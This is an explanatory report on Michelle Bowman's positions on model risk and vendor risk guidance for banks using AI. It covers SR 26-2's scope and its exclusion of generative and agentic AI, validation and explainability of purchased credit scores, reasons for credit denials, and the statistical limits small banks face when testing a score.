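# Michelle Bowman on model risk and vendor risk in banks' use of AI

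## Who Michelle Bowman is and which guidance is at issue

Michelle W. Bowman is the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision and leads its oversight of banks. Since 2020 she has argued that two sets of regulatory guidance, one on the models banks use and one on the outside firms they buy from, should not keep banks, especially small ones, from adopting new technology. Both often apply when a bank uses artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a bank that buys an AI tool to screen loan applications takes on the risks that the model is wrong and that the supplier lets it down.

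Bowman has sat on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors since November 26, 2018. She took office as vice chair on June 9, 2025 for a four-year term, and her seat on the Board runs to January 31, 2034, according to Georgetown University's *Michelle Bowman*. She also chairs the Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation of the Financial Stability Board, an international body where finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their policies. The body's recommendations do not bind American banks, but the post lets her put subjects on an international agenda. In *Modernizing Financial Regulation* (2026), a speech in London on July 13, she described the committee's work on modernizing regulation and supervision.

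Bowman's background is in small banks. She was vice president of Farmers & Drovers Bank in Kansas from 2010 to 2017, then the state's bank commissioner until she joined the Federal Reserve Board, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Michelle Bowman*. Her family owned the bank, which had $181 million in assets, the trade publication BankBeat reported at the time of her confirmation. Since 2015 the Federal Reserve Act has required at least one governor to have community-bank experience, and Bowman was the first to fill that seat.

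### Guidance and how examiners use it

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) and the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation). They write regulations, which bind banks, and publish supervisory guidance, which describes practices they consider sound but is not legally binding. In 2021 the agencies wrote this distinction into their own rules, under which they do not bring enforcement actions for departures from guidance and examiners are not to criticize a bank for "non-compliance" with it.

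In practice banks follow most of the guidance anyway, because of how examinations work. Examiners go through a bank's records, question its staff and judge whether its managers run it in a "safe and sound" way. That legal standard is very broad, and guidance supplies much of the detail. The 2021 rules let examiners point to guidance for examples of sound conduct. If nobody at a bank has checked its credit model, an examiner cannot write that the bank broke the model guidance, but can use much the same facts to write that the bank manages its models unsafely. Findings feed into a confidential rating, and a poor rating can delay a merger or raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance. A bank with a large legal department might dispute a finding, but one with forty employees will probably just do what the examiner suggests.

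In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), her April 27 remarks to a roundtable of federal financial regulators and private firms, Bowman complained that supervisors had over time applied the old model guidance beyond its original purpose. If she is right, a bank could not learn what examiners expected by reading the guidance, and its non-binding status would have offered little reassurance.

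Model risk guidance deals with the harm that follows when a bank relies on a model that is wrong, or uses a sound model for the wrong job. A model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. For example, a bank may fit a model to the records of salaried borrowers and then apply it to farmers, whose income arrives once or twice a year. The bank could then make bad lending decisions even if the model's arithmetic is correct. The agencies therefore advise banks to know which models they have and to put someone in charge of them. They also advise what bankers call validation, in which people who did not build a model check whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie.

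The guidance on third-party risk management covers how a bank vets and selects the outside firms it depends on, contracts with them, monitors them and plans for ending the contracts. It covers the whole relationship because the bank stays responsible to its customers and regulators for what these vendors do in its name. A small bank may buy nearly all its software, and the core service provider that runs its accounts and transactions can be very hard to replace. AI makes managing vendor risk harder because a bank may have to assess a model when the vendor refuses to show how it works.

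Four documents matter for what follows:

- April 2011: the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, its guidance on model risk. ("SR" is the prefix of the letters in which the Federal Reserve sends out supervisory policy.)
- June 2023: the agencies issued joint guidance on third-party risk management, the 2023 third-party guidance, which stays in force until a replacement is final.
- April 17, 2026: the agencies issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 and leaves out generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other content) and agentic AI (AI that plans and carries out tasks in several steps with limited human direction).
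- September 11, 2026: the agencies published a draft, the 2026 third-party proposal, to replace the 2023 guidance.

### The argument of November 2024

Bowman set out her general view of AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, a speech in Washington on November 22, 2024. She was then one of seven governors on the Federal Reserve Board. In a footnote that she repeats in later speeches, she states that the views are her own and not necessarily those of her colleagues on the Board.

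She began with the definition of AI but declined to choose one. A detailed definition goes out of date as the technology changes, while a broad one lasts longer but can lead regulators to treat every use alike. Her examples show how much the uses differ. When a program summarizes a report for an employee, the employee can still catch its mistakes. A program that helps decide who gets a loan affects customers directly and raises harder legal questions, though it might also make credit available to people who have poor credit histories but enough cash flow to repay.

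Bowman cited Treasury figures when she discussed fraud detection. The Treasury's financial crimes unit received more than 15,000 reports of check fraud between February and August 2023, covering over $688 million in actual and attempted transactions. The Treasury also said that its detection tools, including machine learning, had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fiscal year 2024. The $4 billion figure concerns the government's own payments, and machine learning was only part of the effort, so it is weak evidence of what a bank would save. Bowman acknowledged that the frauds might differ in nature.

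Bowman's regulatory argument starts from the claim that existing frameworks already cover many of AI's risks. Banks obtain AI from third parties through cloud companies, licensed products and core service providers. AI can be a source of model risk, with the usual problems of data and governance, and it affects cybersecurity because criminals use it too. She said a bank's use of AI must comply with "current laws and regulations", including those on fair lending, cybersecurity, data privacy, third-party risk management and copyright.

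One item on that list is odd, because the agencies' main text on third-party risk management is guidance, not law. The phrase is defensible, since binding rules do cover some dealings with vendors. Still, a compliance officer at a small bank could understandably confuse guidance with law if a Federal Reserve governor doesn't separate them in a prepared speech.

Bowman concluded from the scope of existing rules that regulators need not hurry to write new ones, and she asked them to understand the technology before deciding whether to change anything. She acknowledged that much of the development of AI happens well outside banking, that regulators often trail the banks they supervise, and that they compete with private employers for the same few specialists. She proposed hiring and training staff, but admitted that this would remain difficult.

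She then asked regulators to be open to banks' use of AI, an attitude she called "technology agnosticism". Under this approach, a supervisor focuses more on what a bank does with a tool than on what kind of tool it is. The supervisor considers the scope of the use and its consequences, the data behind it, and the bank's ability to manage the risk, and examines high-risk uses more closely than low-risk ones. She thought that grouping everything called AI together was an inefficient way to find dangers to a bank's soundness, though it may help to track how fast banks adopt AI.

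Bowman also said that before adding rules, regulators should do what she called a gap analysis, in which they look for risks that no current rule covers and check whether the current framework is fit for its purpose. That check matters for what came later because regulators could conclude from it that existing guidance covers too much.

Bowman's underlying concern is that overly strict regulation can push activity out of banks. She and others use "the perimeter" to mean the boundary of federal bank regulation, which covers banks and their affiliates but not, for example, a money transmitter with only a state license. If federal regulators' caution makes a use of AI too troublesome for banks, less closely supervised firms may take it up, and their losses can still spread to banks. Strict regulation would then produce only what she called "a façade of safety". This is plausible, but she named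 no AI service that had moved out of banking for this reason. The concern also applies less to a tool that a bank uses on its own paperwork, where too much caution is more likely to mean that nobody at the bank uses the tool. She counted that as a harm too, because banks lose efficiency and fail to stop some fraud.

She recognized that leniency has risks. She said firms that use AI have to spend enough on risk management and legal compliance, and that unmonitored AI can harm customers and produce unintended results, such as the false outputs of generative models. She thought banks had generally been careful, unlike some other users of AI. If so, that supports giving banks more freedom, but it may equally be a sign that supervision had worked.

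Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, had warned the day before against giving financial firms too much leeway with AI and wanted regulators and banks to "co-learn" about it, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman* (2024). He and Bowman both wanted regulators to learn more about AI, but he favored giving banks less freedom in the meantime than she did.

### What changed when she became vice chair

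As a governor, Bowman refused to support the 2023 third-party guidance, but the agencies issued it anyway. In June 2025 she became Vice Chair for Supervision, a role in which she could shape its replacement. By law, the Vice Chair develops policy recommendations for the Board on the firms it supervises, and oversees their supervision. She still needs the votes of other governors, and a joint text also needs the agreement of the OCC and the FDIC.

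When Bowman took on her new role, her emphasis moved from leaving the existing framework alone to changing it. In *Embracing Innovation*, a speech to a blockchain conference in Wyoming on August 19, 2025, she promised to change the Federal Reserve's "culture and attitude" toward new technology and said that existing guidance may in some cases be "inadequate and inappropriate" for emerging technology. Nine months earlier, she had stressed how much of AI's risk the existing frameworks already covered. The two positions are compatible, since guidance can apply to a new tool but suit it poorly.

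Most of the Wyoming speech concerned digital assets, not AI, but two of its general principles bear on guidance. The first was regulatory certainty, because a firm will not invest in a product for banks if it cannot tell how regulators will judge it. The second was tailoring, which means fitting supervisors' expectations to the facts of each case rather than to an imagined worst case. The two can conflict, because an expectation that depends on each bank's facts is harder to know in advance than a flat rule. Bowman kept the limits she had set in 2024, including consumer protection and the safety of the bank.

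By then the Federal Reserve had begun to change how its examiners work. In June 2025 the Board announced that they would no longer consider "reputational risk", the danger of a customer or product damaging a bank's good name. In August it ended a separate program for supervising new activities and returned the work to ordinary examiners. The Board had created the program in 2023, mainly to monitor banks' dealings in cryptocurrency, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman* (2025).

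The agencies issued SR 26-2 in April 2026. Ten days later, Bowman told the Washington roundtable that the third-party guidance had been vague in scope and application "for too long", and that the Federal Reserve was simplifying it. She asked about the same things as in 2024: whether a bank uses AI for material tasks, how many employees have access to it, and whether it directly affects customers. She also said that regulators "should assess" whether their guidance was fit for the future. The agencies had already changed the first of the two texts, but the gap analysis she had wanted before any new rules was apparently unfinished, or at least she reported no results from it.

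Bowman has also argued for tailoring in her international work. In July 2026 the Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, a project of the committee she chairs. At an online event about the consultation, she argued that regulators should not apply rules built for large, complex AI systems uniformly to smaller institutions (InvestmentNews, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*, 2026).

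Her speech of October 1, 2026, reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Federal Reserve Vice Chair Michelle Bowman on modernizing financial regulation* (2026), is about a capital requirement for the largest banks and does not change the principles. The requirement did not vary with the riskiness of the banks' assets, so it discouraged them from trading even government bonds. The agencies loosened it, and Bowman reported that dealers' holdings of those bonds rose from roughly $600 billion to over $700 billion by the end of April. She concluded that regulators must revisit a rule when data show that it does not work as intended.

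In her AI speeches of 2024, August 2025 and April 2026, Bowman offers no data of that kind about guidance. She does not name a bank that gave up an AI project because of SR 11-7 or the 2023 third-party guidance, or estimate how many did. Much of her evidence seems to come from conversation. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (2026), a January speech to California bank presidents, she called direct outreach the most effective way to learn bankers' views on improving supervision. Bankers know better than anyone what examiners ask of them, so their accounts are good evidence that guidance takes their time and money. But they also have an interest in being asked for less, so their accounts are much weaker evidence that guidance costs more than the losses it prevents.

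## Deciding which guidance covers an AI tool

Guidance on models can only burden a bank if it applies to the tool the bank wants to use. That now depends on SR 26-2, the text of which is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies did not write it as a checklist, but its provisions on scope come down to four questions, which a bank can take in order:

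1. Is the tool a "model" as the guidance defines the word?
2. Is it generative or agentic AI?
3. Does the bank have more than $30 billion in assets or, if not, unusual exposure to model risk?
4. How material is the use?

A tool falls outside the guidance if it is not a model, if it is generative or agentic, or if the bank is small and its model risk is ordinary. For any other tool, materiality determines how much oversight the bank should give it.

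### What counts as a model

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. A program that estimates an applicant's chance of default from thousands of past loans is therefore a model, but one that only adds up the applicant's debts is not.

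The 2011 definition, in SR 11-7, was broader. It covered quantitative methods, simple or complex, that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions. It also covered methods that relied entirely on expert judgment for their inputs, as long as the output was quantitative. SR 11-7 had no asset threshold, although the Federal Reserve told banks to take their size and use of models into account. When the FDIC adopted the text in 2017, it generally left out banks with less than $1 billion in assets.

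Bowman complains that supervisors stretched the 2011 guidance beyond its purpose, but its wording may be as much to blame as the examiners. The guidance defined "model" so broadly that an examiner who asked how a bank had tested an elaborate spreadsheet was arguably just applying the text. The law firm Davis Polk reports a common view that the guidance was too prescriptive and also unclear in key areas.

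The new definition is also unclear in places, because the agencies do not explain what "complex" means. A scorecard that weighs six facts about a borrower rests on statistical theory but is fairly simple. Fixed rules can also be based on statistics. If a vendor analyzed past fraud to choose the amount above which its software blocks a payment, a bank could not be sure that the exclusion for rule-based software applies.

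### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are what the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving." The agencies do not define generative or agentic AI.

The exclusion changes little for a tool that only writes text, since a summary is not a quantitative estimate and the tool would not meet the definition anyway. It matters more for a language model that reads a loan file and returns a probability of default. That tool does the same job as an ordinary credit model, but the footnote, read literally, excludes it from the guidance. A large bank could therefore replace a credit model with a tool that is harder to check and have less guidance to follow.

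In her April 2026 remarks, Bowman defended the exclusion by arguing that new technology may need a different approach and that supervisors had overextended SR 11-7. She cited Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that finds weaknesses in software, as an example of how quickly the technology is changing. Rapid change is a good reason not to write detailed rules for such systems, but a weaker reason to withhold broad principles, such as having someone independent check a tool before the bank relies on it, because these principles don't depend on how the tool works.

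Bowman also said that the revised guidance "applies narrowly to traditional models and basic AI applications". The phrase "basic AI applications" is misleading, because the footnote keeps all AI models that are neither generative nor agentic within the guidance, however complex they are. At a large bank, for example, SR 26-2 applies to a neural network that weighs thousands of variables to set credit limits. A banker who relied on the speech alone might wrongly conclude that an advanced machine-learning model was exempt.

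The exclusion also fits poorly with the "technology agnosticism" Bowman recommended in 2024, because the footnote excludes tools by type rather than by use. One could defend it as a temporary measure while the agencies decide what to say about generative AI. In the same April remarks, Bowman asked which parts of model risk management should apply to AI but did not answer.

### Bank size and materiality

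The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They reason that smaller banks usually have controls that suit their size. The guidance may still apply to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex enough to create significant model risk, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. The agencies don't say how many models or which activities would make the guidance apply.

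The OCC's wording adds some confusion. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, states in a note to community banks that the guidance applies to all of them, "subject to the limitations discussed in the guidance". The guidance itself refers to "generally excluding" banks below the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but a small national bank that read only the note could easily overestimate what it has to do.

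Where SR 26-2 applies, a bank judges a model's materiality by its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio affected. The agencies generally see more risk in models whose purpose is to help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A simple model used for $5 billion of loans can therefore deserve more attention than a complex one that forecasts queues at branches.

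Bowman (2026) also emphasizes materiality in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, her July speech on the Financial Stability Board's draft report. She wanted financial institutions to be specific about how they use AI and whether the use is material to their business or to their legal and regulatory duties. In her view, the answer should determine the type and intensity of controls, and supervisors should oversee lower-risk uses less intensively. Her test is broader than the one in SR 26-2 because it also covers generative tools.

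The call for tailoring in the same speech is hard to dispute where a small bank's uses of AI are simple, but it leaves open how closely to oversee a small bank with a complex use. If one purchased score decides most of a small bank's consumer loans, the use is highly material to the bank and its borrowers. Oversight would then be close if it were tailored to materiality, but lighter if it were tailored to the bank's size.

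### Three tools at two banks

Suppose a bank with $2 billion in assets uses three tools. A vendor supplies credit scores from a non-generative machine learning model it trained on past borrowers' records. A generative assistant summarizes loan files for loan officers. A payment filter, whose rule was set without statistics, holds every transfer above $10,000 to a new recipient until an employee approves it. The table shows which guidance, if any, covers each tool at this bank and at one with $50 billion in assets.

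| Tool | A model as defined? | Generative or agentic? | Does SR 26-2 apply at $2 billion? | Does SR 26-2 apply at $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Yes | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Loan-file assistant | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| Payment filter | No | No | No | No |

At the smaller bank, SR 26-2 will usually apply to none of the three tools. Only the credit score is in doubt. A single purchased score for local loans probably would not trigger the exception for unusual model risk, but it could if the bank used the score to lend nationwide through an online partner. At the larger bank, the guidance clearly covers the score. The score is also material because it drives lending decisions, so the bank should validate it thoroughly. The guidance does not cover the other two tools at a bank of any size.

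The smaller bank still has to follow the law, including the fair-lending statutes, which apply even when a vendor supplies the score. It also has its own risk management, and the third-party guidance applies to what it buys. But a small national bank has less written guidance on credit scores than before, because when the OCC adopted the new guidance, it withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, along with an appendix on safety and compliance.

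Exempting small banks makes sense for each bank considered alone, because a mistake at a $2 billion bank can do limited damage to the financial system. The case is weaker when many small banks buy the same score, because one flaw can affect borrowers at all of them. SR 26-2 usually won't apply to these banks, so any check on the score would have to come through their relationships with the vendor.

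### What examiners can still criticize

In SR 26-2, the agencies repeat their 2021 position that non-compliance with guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote to that sentence, they add that supervisory action may follow violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

The scope of the footnote's exception depends on what counts as unsafe, which the OCC and the FDIC have since narrowed. Their joint rule of August 27, 2026, which took effect on November 2, gave "unsafe or unsound practice" its first binding regulatory definition, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already done harm or be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's finances or put the deposit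 insurance fund at material risk of loss, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

For banks under those two agencies, the new definition makes it harder for an examiner to cite a missing validation as an unsafe practice. The examiner would probably also have to show that material financial harm was likely. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but Crowell reports that it adopted comparable standards through guidance. This fits Bowman's stated aim of concentrating supervision on material financial risk.

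A test based on financial harm to the bank can miss harm to customers. If a bank turns down good borrowers because of a faulty score, it loses some business but is in no danger. An examiner would then have to find a violation of law, such as discrimination. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee objected to the higher standard in October for a different reason, warning that it could obstruct oversight of growing AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

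### Whether the exclusion leaves banks without direction

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the generative AI exclusion but accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models badly and that the agencies were right to remove it. Its complaint is that the agencies put nothing in its place, although examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor these systems. The article's best argument concerns agentic AI. Under SR 11-7, a bank could name an owner and an independent validator for each model. When several agents work in sequence, each acts on the previous agent's output, so a mistake can spread and nobody may be clearly responsible for the result.

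In the same footnote as the exclusion, the agencies reply that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool that SR 26-2 does not cover. Bowman likewise expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. This makes clear that the bank is responsible, but gives it little help in judging whether its controls are good enough. A large bank can adapt the model risk staff and procedures it built under SR 11-7. A small bank may have neither, though it may also use AI for little more than drafting and summaries.

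Other commentators put more weight on duties and powers that already exist. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks must face the risks even without definitive guidance. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. But if banks must learn from examiners what is acceptable, they still can't tell from the written guidance what supervisors expect, which was Bowman's complaint.

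The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They had apparently not done so by early December, since the OCC's bulletins, where a joint request would normally appear, include none through December 2 (OCC, 2026). Regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

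The OCC went further on its own on November 4, when it issued a framework for its examiners. It describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI because SR 26-2 covers the rest. The document refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks may rank uses by their potential consequences, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. It says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By that standard, the generative assistant at the $2 billion bank is probably a low risk. The payment filter would deserve more attention if the bank let it release money without an employee's approval.

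This approach is closer to Bowman's emphasis on use than SR 26-2 is, and it answers part of the critics' complaint. However, the framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. A sensible bank will read it anyway to see what examiners may ask. Some of the ideas will be familiar, since the OCC considers certain principles of model risk management instructive for generative AI too, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

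The framework is only for OCC examiners, and many small banks have state charters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. In January, before the agencies issued SR 26-2, a discussion draft from House Financial Services Committee Democrats, the *Model Risk Management Modernization Act* (2026), proposed giving regulators a year to clarify how model risk guidance applies to models that make substantial use of AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies, which had excluded agentic AI.

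## Testing an AI model for explainability, data and results

A bank that knows which guidance covers a tool still has to find out whether the tool works. SR 26-2 contains the agencies' current advice on this, and a bank outside its scope can use the same method. With the purchased credit score, for example, the bank needs to know how often the score is right. It also needs to know why the score led it to refuse a particular applicant, which is often harder to find out.

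### Validation under SR 26-2

The agencies divide validation into a review of the model's design, a comparison of its predictions with real results, and monitoring while the bank uses it.

The banking agencies call the quality of a model's design "conceptual soundness". To judge it, reviewers examine the model's assumptions, the choice of data and the tests its developers ran. This is fairly easy for an old-fashioned scorecard, which gives each fact about the borrower a weight. A reviewer can ask, for example, whether it makes sense that more debt lowers the score. A neural network may have many thousands of weights, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself. In the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, the agencies therefore accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory.

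An interpretability measure might show how the predicted default rate changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. A reviewer could also benchmark the model by scoring the same applicants with a simpler one and studying the cases where the two disagree. These methods are decent substitutes for theory, but they don't fully replace it. If debt leads to default for an economic reason, the pattern will probably last, whereas an unexplained correlation in old loan records may not. A benchmark that uses the same records can also repeat the same mistake.

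In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's output with what happened. If errors persist beyond limits the bank has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. This check is incomplete for credit scores, because a bank observes repayment only on the loans it makes. If it refuses good borrowers because of a faulty score, its default figures will not show the mistake.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The agencies allow exceptions in urgent cases, but the bank should then explain the model's limitations to the relevant people and consider restricting its use. Monitoring continues after launch because customers, products and markets change. If a model deteriorates, the bank might apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output, while it works on a better version.

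The agencies also describe "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need the skill to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how the bank organizes its risk staff. This gives a bank with few specialists some flexibility in who reviews its models. It is also risky, because developers who check their own work can be rigorous and still miss an assumption they never thought to question.

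### Models the bank cannot open

Part VII of SR 26-2 covers models that banks buy. The agencies say a vendor may withhold the code, data or method as proprietary, but the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or an outside party validate the model, and keep checking whether it remains accurate and fit for its purpose. If the vendor customizes the model, the bank should document and justify the adjustments.

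The agencies do not explain how a bank can understand development data that it never sees. The bank can learn something by testing the model from outside, for example by scoring old applications whose outcomes it already knows, or by submitting the same application twice with one fact changed. These tests could expose an odd result, such as a lower score for a higher income. They probably would not reveal that the vendor built the model using data only from salaried city borrowers, or that one column of the data was wrong for a year. The bank depends on the vendor to disclose such facts, and therefore on its contract with the vendor.

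### Bowman's remarks and the documents behind them

Bowman has said fairly little about how to test a model. In November 2024 she linked AI's model risk to "associated data management and governance concerns" but did not elaborate. She noted that some false outputs from generative AI did no significant harm because people found them during testing, before customers were involved. She also suggested that a person could act as a "filter" or "reality check" on AI output, and that AI could do the same for human analysis.

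In her July 14 video address *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, Bowman (2026) repeated almost word for word her 2024 remark that using AI in credit decisions presents "more substantial legal compliance challenges" than other uses. She did not say what the challenges were.

Bowman does not use the word "explainability" in either of those speeches, in her April and May 2026 remarks, or in those she gave at the Financial Stability Board's event on July 7. But two documents she has cited or initiated deal with the problem directly, so the word's absence doesn't show that she ignores it.

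On March 31, 2021, federal regulators published a request for information on banks' use of AI, and Bowman cited the request in 2024. Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, had said in January 2021 that the Fed was exploring whether banks needed more "supervisory clarity", according to regreport.info's *In bank application of AI, Fed exploring supervisory clarity, governor says* (2021). The regulators asked how banks manage AI whose workings they cannot fully explain, and how they check the quality of the data. They also asked about "dynamic updating", in which an algorithm changes without human intervention, so that a bank could end up using a rather different model from the one it validated months earlier.

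The later document came from Bowman's committee. Bowman initiated the work when she set the committee's priorities in late 2025, and Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led it. The consultation draft, the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), is dated June 10, although Bowman placed its publication in July in her July 14 speech. The final report came out on October 15, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Like the draft, it has 12 voluntary practices, but it adds material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks.

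Both versions cover generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. When Bowman defended that exclusion in April, her international committee was already preparing general principles for testing these tools. This weakens the argument that the tools are changing too fast for such principles.

### How much explanation is enough

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board defines explainability as the extent to which humans can understand how a model generates outputs from inputs. The board distinguishes this from transparency, which is how much appropriate information about a model reaches the people concerned. If a vendor keeps a simple scorecard secret, the bank lacks transparency even though the model would be easy to explain. A bank could have all the code of a neural network and still not know why one applicant scored 610, so getting more documents from a vendor may not be enough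 to explain a model's outputs.

The draft also distinguishes global from local explainability. In credit scoring, a global explanation identifies what drives scores across all borrowers, while a local one identifies what drove one borrower's score. They can differ a lot. For example, debt might matter most overall, but an applicant with no debt might score badly because of a short credit history.

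Banks usually obtain such explanations by applying a separate method after the model has produced its output. The board warns that related inputs can affect the results of these methods. For example, if applicants with short job histories also tend to have small savings, one method might attribute a low score mainly to job history and another mainly to savings, and both explanations would look plausible. The board suggests combining methods where appropriate. Agreement between methods supports an explanation, but less strongly if they share an assumption.

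How much explainability matters depends on how the model is used. The board thinks a less explainable model may be justified in some fraud detection if it predicts better, while credit decisions may warrant greater explainability because they affect customers. This is close to Bowman's view that the use should determine the controls. Where explanations are poor, a bank can compensate by restricting the model's use, testing it under extreme conditions, comparing it with an alternative model or having people review more of its output. If the remaining risk is still too high, the bank should consider a more explainable model or not using AI, even if the replacement performs worse.

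A bank will not always have to make that sacrifice. In one of the draft's case studies, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the non-AI model already in use. The new model did not consistently beat the old one in tests, and its training data did not represent the data it would be used on. It was also harder to assess. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

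### Reasons for refusing credit

Explainability is partly a legal matter for lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle rejected applicants to a statement of the reasons. The lender can include the reasons in its notice or tell the applicant how to request them. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. Under Regulation B, telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

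The regulation makes no exception for AI. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for missing or vague reasons. The duty to give reasons is in the regulation itself and would apply without the bureau's statement.

A lender has to name the factors that counted most against the applicant, but it need not describe how the model combined them. "Too many recent applications for credit" can be an adequate reason if it is true. The lender therefore needs a reliable explanation of the individual decision, which a general description of the model will not provide.

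It is hard to make sure that the stated reasons are true. If a bank's explanation method picks savings when job history lowered the score, the refusal letter will look normal but be wrong. The applicant may then spend a year building savings and get refused again. A small bank that buys its score will probably buy the reasons with it, usually as a short list of codes returned with each result. The bank can test these reasons crudely by improving the named factor in a copy of the application and checking whether the score rises noticeably.

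The duty to state reasons is one of the firmer checks on a small bank's use of AI because failing to give them breaks the law, while failing to validate a model does not.

### Data and human reviewers

The Financial Stability Board's draft devotes a whole practice to the "data management" concerns that Bowman mentioned in 2024. The board describes how banks record where data came from and how it changed before reaching the model. Banks also check the data's quality before launch and watch for drift, meaning that new data gradually comes to differ from the old. If a contract or the law keeps a bank from seeing a vendor's data, the bank can instead assess the vendor's data practices and quality controls. That is a reasonable fallback, though the data may be worse than those practices and controls suggest.

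The board also warns about overfitting, where a model performs well on the data used to build it but poorly on new data. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the vendor measured it on loans that were not used to develop the model.

Generative AI is harder to test because there may be no single right answer. Two good summaries of a loan file can use different words, and a small change in the instructions can noticeably change the result. The board suggests having subject-matter experts evaluate the output and repeating the same request at different times to see whether the output stays stable. For the loan-file assistant, a bank could have loan officers check fifty summaries against the original files and count the invented or missing facts.

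Bowman's human "reality check" is a good safeguard only if the reviewer checks the AI's work carefully. The board points out that people can come to rely too much on a system and says reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests tracking how often they override the AI. If an officer accepts 400 summaries in a row, the AI may be excellent, or the officer may have stopped reading the files. The bank can find out which by planting a few errors in the summaries.

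### When a bank has too few loans

Even a bank that does everything right may not have enough loans to learn whether a score works. Suppose the vendor's score predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default, and 6% do. The table shows how strong this evidence is for a bank with 100 loans and for one with 1,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of defaults typically differs from the expected number by chance, is the square root of n × 0.04 × 0.96, where n is the number of loans.

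| Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations | Chance of at least this many defaults if the score is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | About 21% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 6.2 | 3.2 | About 0.15% |

The bank with 1,000 loans has good reason to think that the score is wrong. The bank with 100 loans would see a result at least this bad about one time in five even if the score were perfect, so it cannot tell whether the model is wrong or the result is due to chance. It would need roughly 384 loans for the same error to equal two standard deviations, a common threshold for treating a gap as more than chance. At 100 loans a year, making that many would take nearly four years, plus the time it takes for loans to go bad.

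The calculation assumes that defaults are independent, meaning that one borrower's default doesn't change the probability of another's. This is often untrue of local lending, because a drought or a plant closure hits many borrowers at once. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is only 0.01, the standard deviation for 1,000 loans rises from 6.2 to about 20.5, and the gap shrinks from 3.2 standard deviations to about 1.0, so the larger bank can't be sure either.

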